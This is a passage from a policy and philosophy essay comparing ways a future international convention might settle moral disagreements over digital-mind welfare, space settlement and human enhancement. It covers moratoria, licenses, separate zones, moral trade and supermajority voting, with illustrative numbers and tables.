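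For space, the same essay discusses requiring approval from several countries before anyone claims resources, and allowing trips beyond the solar system only for verified scientific purposes. Some limits could take effect only once the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's. Delayed limits may be easier to negotiate because they restrict nobody today.

Licenses can also limit speed. In the earlier population example, digital minds doubled every six months and outnumbered humans after six and a half years. If quotas let the population double only every ten years, the same 13 doublings would take 130 years. People who hoped for trillions of happy minds could still get them eventually, and everyone else would have several generations to adapt. A speed limit on settlement might also reduce the incentive to race in Hanson's model, because colonists would gain nothing by launching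 early if they could not arrive before a set date.

However, a license offers little to people who think an act is wrong in itself. Opponents of embryo research would probably see a license for it as official approval. German legislators objected to a cloning treaty that merely failed to mention such research.

Whoever writes the details of the license also has a lot of power. The license would amount to a ban if inspectors demanded proof that a program could not suffer, since nobody could provide it, and to permission if they accepted the company's word.

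### Separate zones

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argued that no single community could be ideal for everyone. His "framework for utopia" would let people found communities on almost any principles, including very strict ones, as long as members could leave and no community imposed its vision on the others. MacAskill compares this with "Archipelago", the blogger Scott Alexander's idea of giving each group an island to run as it likes. MacAskill's own version is a "morally exploratory world", where he hopes the best societies would win out over time because people chose to live in them.

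A convention could create zones by limiting some bans to certain territories. Bognar's example about height shows why this might be better than any worldwide rule. Couples who want only a competitive advantage for their children are better off if no one enhances height, while couples who value height for its own sake are better off if they all do. A single rule must leave some of these couples worse off, but separate zones could give each group the rule it prefers. This benefit disappears if children from both zones later compete for the same jobs.

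Zones could work even better in space. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse in Forethought's *Better Futures* series, describes a scenario in which most people would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia, while a minority wants as much well-being as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies. Both groups would then get nearly the best future they could hope for.

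Confining a practice to certain zones does not answer the objection that it harms victims inside them. People who believe that someone is tormenting digital minds will not be reassured that it happens in another zone. Stephen Douglas's popular sovereignty was also a system of zones, and it did nothing for the people enslaved in a territory that voted for slavery.

Nozick's answer to oppression inside a community was the freedom to leave, but a mind that runs on its owner's computers cannot leave unless someone moves it and pays for other computers to run it. The enforcer could guarantee both, but an owner might design minds that never ask to leave. Owners who regard the minds they own as software would also reject a right of exit, because it would treat those minds as persons. Enhanced children have a related problem, since they can move away when they grow up but their genes will still be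 altered.

### Trading across moral disagreements

People who disagree about several questions can trade concessions. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines this as trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In Ord's example, Victoria cares mostly about animals and Paul about global poverty. She agrees to give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty if Paul becomes a vegetarian. Each makes a small sacrifice for something the other cares about, and both think the world is better as a result.

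Tomasik (2013) argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that people who want to reduce suffering could gain from deals like this in the future. Suppose expansionists and suffering reducers each have a recognized claim to 500 galaxies. The expansionists get 1 point from each galaxy they settle and don't care about digital minds. The suffering reducers get 0.1 points from each galaxy they keep, but lose 1 point for every galaxy where people run digital minds without welfare standards. Meeting the standards would reduce the value the expansionists get from their galaxies by 5 percent.

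The suffering reducers offer 400 of their galaxies if the expansionists accept the standards everywhere (these numbers are again only illustrative):

| | No deal | Deal |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxies the expansionists hold | 500 | 900 |
| Galaxies without welfare standards | 500 | 0 |
| Value to the expansionists | 500 | 855 |
| Value to the suffering reducers | −450 | 10 |

Both sides gain a great deal. In fact, any payment from 27 to 500 galaxies would leave both better off than no deal.

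Ord stresses that people measure their gains from a trade against what would happen without it. The permissive default therefore favors the expansionists here too, because they can run digital minds however they like until someone gives them something in exchange for stopping. If the suffering reducers had started with only 20 galaxies, they could have traded them for standards covering at most 400 of the 1,000. If the expansionists had claimed everything before the talks began, the suffering reducers would have had nothing to offer. To make such trades possible, the convention would have to divide up claims to space before anyone settles it.

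Some disagreements also leave little room for a deal. Forethought gives the example of Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but worship different gods. Either could probably gain more by trading with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Two groups that each want every galaxy for a different purpose are in the same position as Annie and Bob.

The more serious danger is extortion. The expansionists might threaten to create millions of suffering minds, solely as leverage, unless the suffering reducers handed over more galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if bad outcomes weigh much more heavily than good ones, threats carried out with even a small share of resources could destroy most of the future's value. People with good values could lose most of what they own by giving in to threats, even if nobody ever carried one out. The convention could try to ban such threats,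 but MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure every side would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them.

It is also hard to tell a threat from an offer. "Pay us or we will run these minds without standards" is a hard bargain if the speakers had already planned to run them that way, and extortion if they had not. Ord describes a similar problem of "counterfactual trust" in an example where Victoria pays Paul to be a vegetarian, though he might have become one anyway. He contrasts this with "factual trust", which concerns whether each side keeps its promise. No contract can establish what people would have done without it, even if superintelligent AI makes contracts that nobody could break, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

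Ord also worries that someone might start eating meat just to be paid to stop. He doubts that this would make moral trade harmful overall, since people would stop making offers that they believed did more harm than good. That may be too optimistic in the case of digital minds, because people who believe that a billion minds are already suffering will find it hard to stop paying.

### Supermajority votes

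A convention could also adopt a ban despite a few objections. Barrett and Schmidt suggest that a law "approximates" public justification if an overwhelming majority of reasonable people can accept it. Raising the number of votes a ban needs makes the convention less likely to enforce a bad ban but more likely to reject a good one.

Suppose there are ten delegates, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of judging a proposed ban correctly:

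| Votes needed | Chance that a good ban fails | Chance that a bad ban passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (uncontested-only rule) | 89% | Below 0.01% |
| 8 | 32% | Below 0.01% |
| 6 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 1 (single-objector rule) | Below 0.01% | 89% |

Raising the threshold from six votes to eight prevents a few bad bans but blocks many more good ones. When good and bad proposals are equally common, the higher threshold is worthwhile only if passing a bad ban is at least 46 times as harmful as blocking a good one. That might be true of a ban that nobody could repeal.

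These figures, like those for the unilateralist's curse, depend on the assumption that the delegates err independently and agree on what counts as an error. If they disagree about values instead, a supermajority rule sets how many people must want a ban before the convention may impose it on the rest.

A three-quarters rule takes away D's power to undo every ban. When D joined A, B and C, the uncontested-only rule moved all three results to 10. If three votes out of four had been enough, the results would have stayed at 9, 7 and 8. These are still the results that the most permissive of the other three wanted, so the three-quarters rule protects the convention from one extreme newcomer but doesn't move it much toward the middle.

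### How the devices compare

| Device | What permissive systems get | What restrictive systems get | What the enforcer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | A fair amount, if the ban really ends | A fair amount, if waiting teaches people something | A lot, but temporarily: enforce a full ban |
| License | A lot: the act goes ahead | Some protection for victims, but nothing for people who reject the act itself | The most: inspect license holders and judge whether they comply |
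| Zones | A lot within their own territory | A lot if they dislike the competition, little if they fear for victims | A moderate amount: guard borders and the right to leave |
| Moral trade | At least as much as without a deal | As much as they can afford to buy | A moderate amount: enforce contracts and stop threats |
| Supermajority vote | Less, because they lose their veto | More, if enough others agree | Enforce a longer list against people who voted no |

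Moral trade is the only device here that D would have a reason to accept, and zones are the best option for adults who want to enhance themselves. For digital minds, a license does the most to protect possible victims while still allowing good lives. But it is also the furthest from a night-watchman's job, because the enforcer would become a regulator with an army, deciding how companies must treat billions of minds.

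The convention could reduce that danger by writing the welfare standards itself and leaving inspections and licenses to national agencies. The enforcer would then act only against people who had no license. Some countries would be tempted to sell licenses cheaply and inspect very little, much as some governments now do when they register foreign ships. To prevent this, the convention would need someone to check the national agencies' work.
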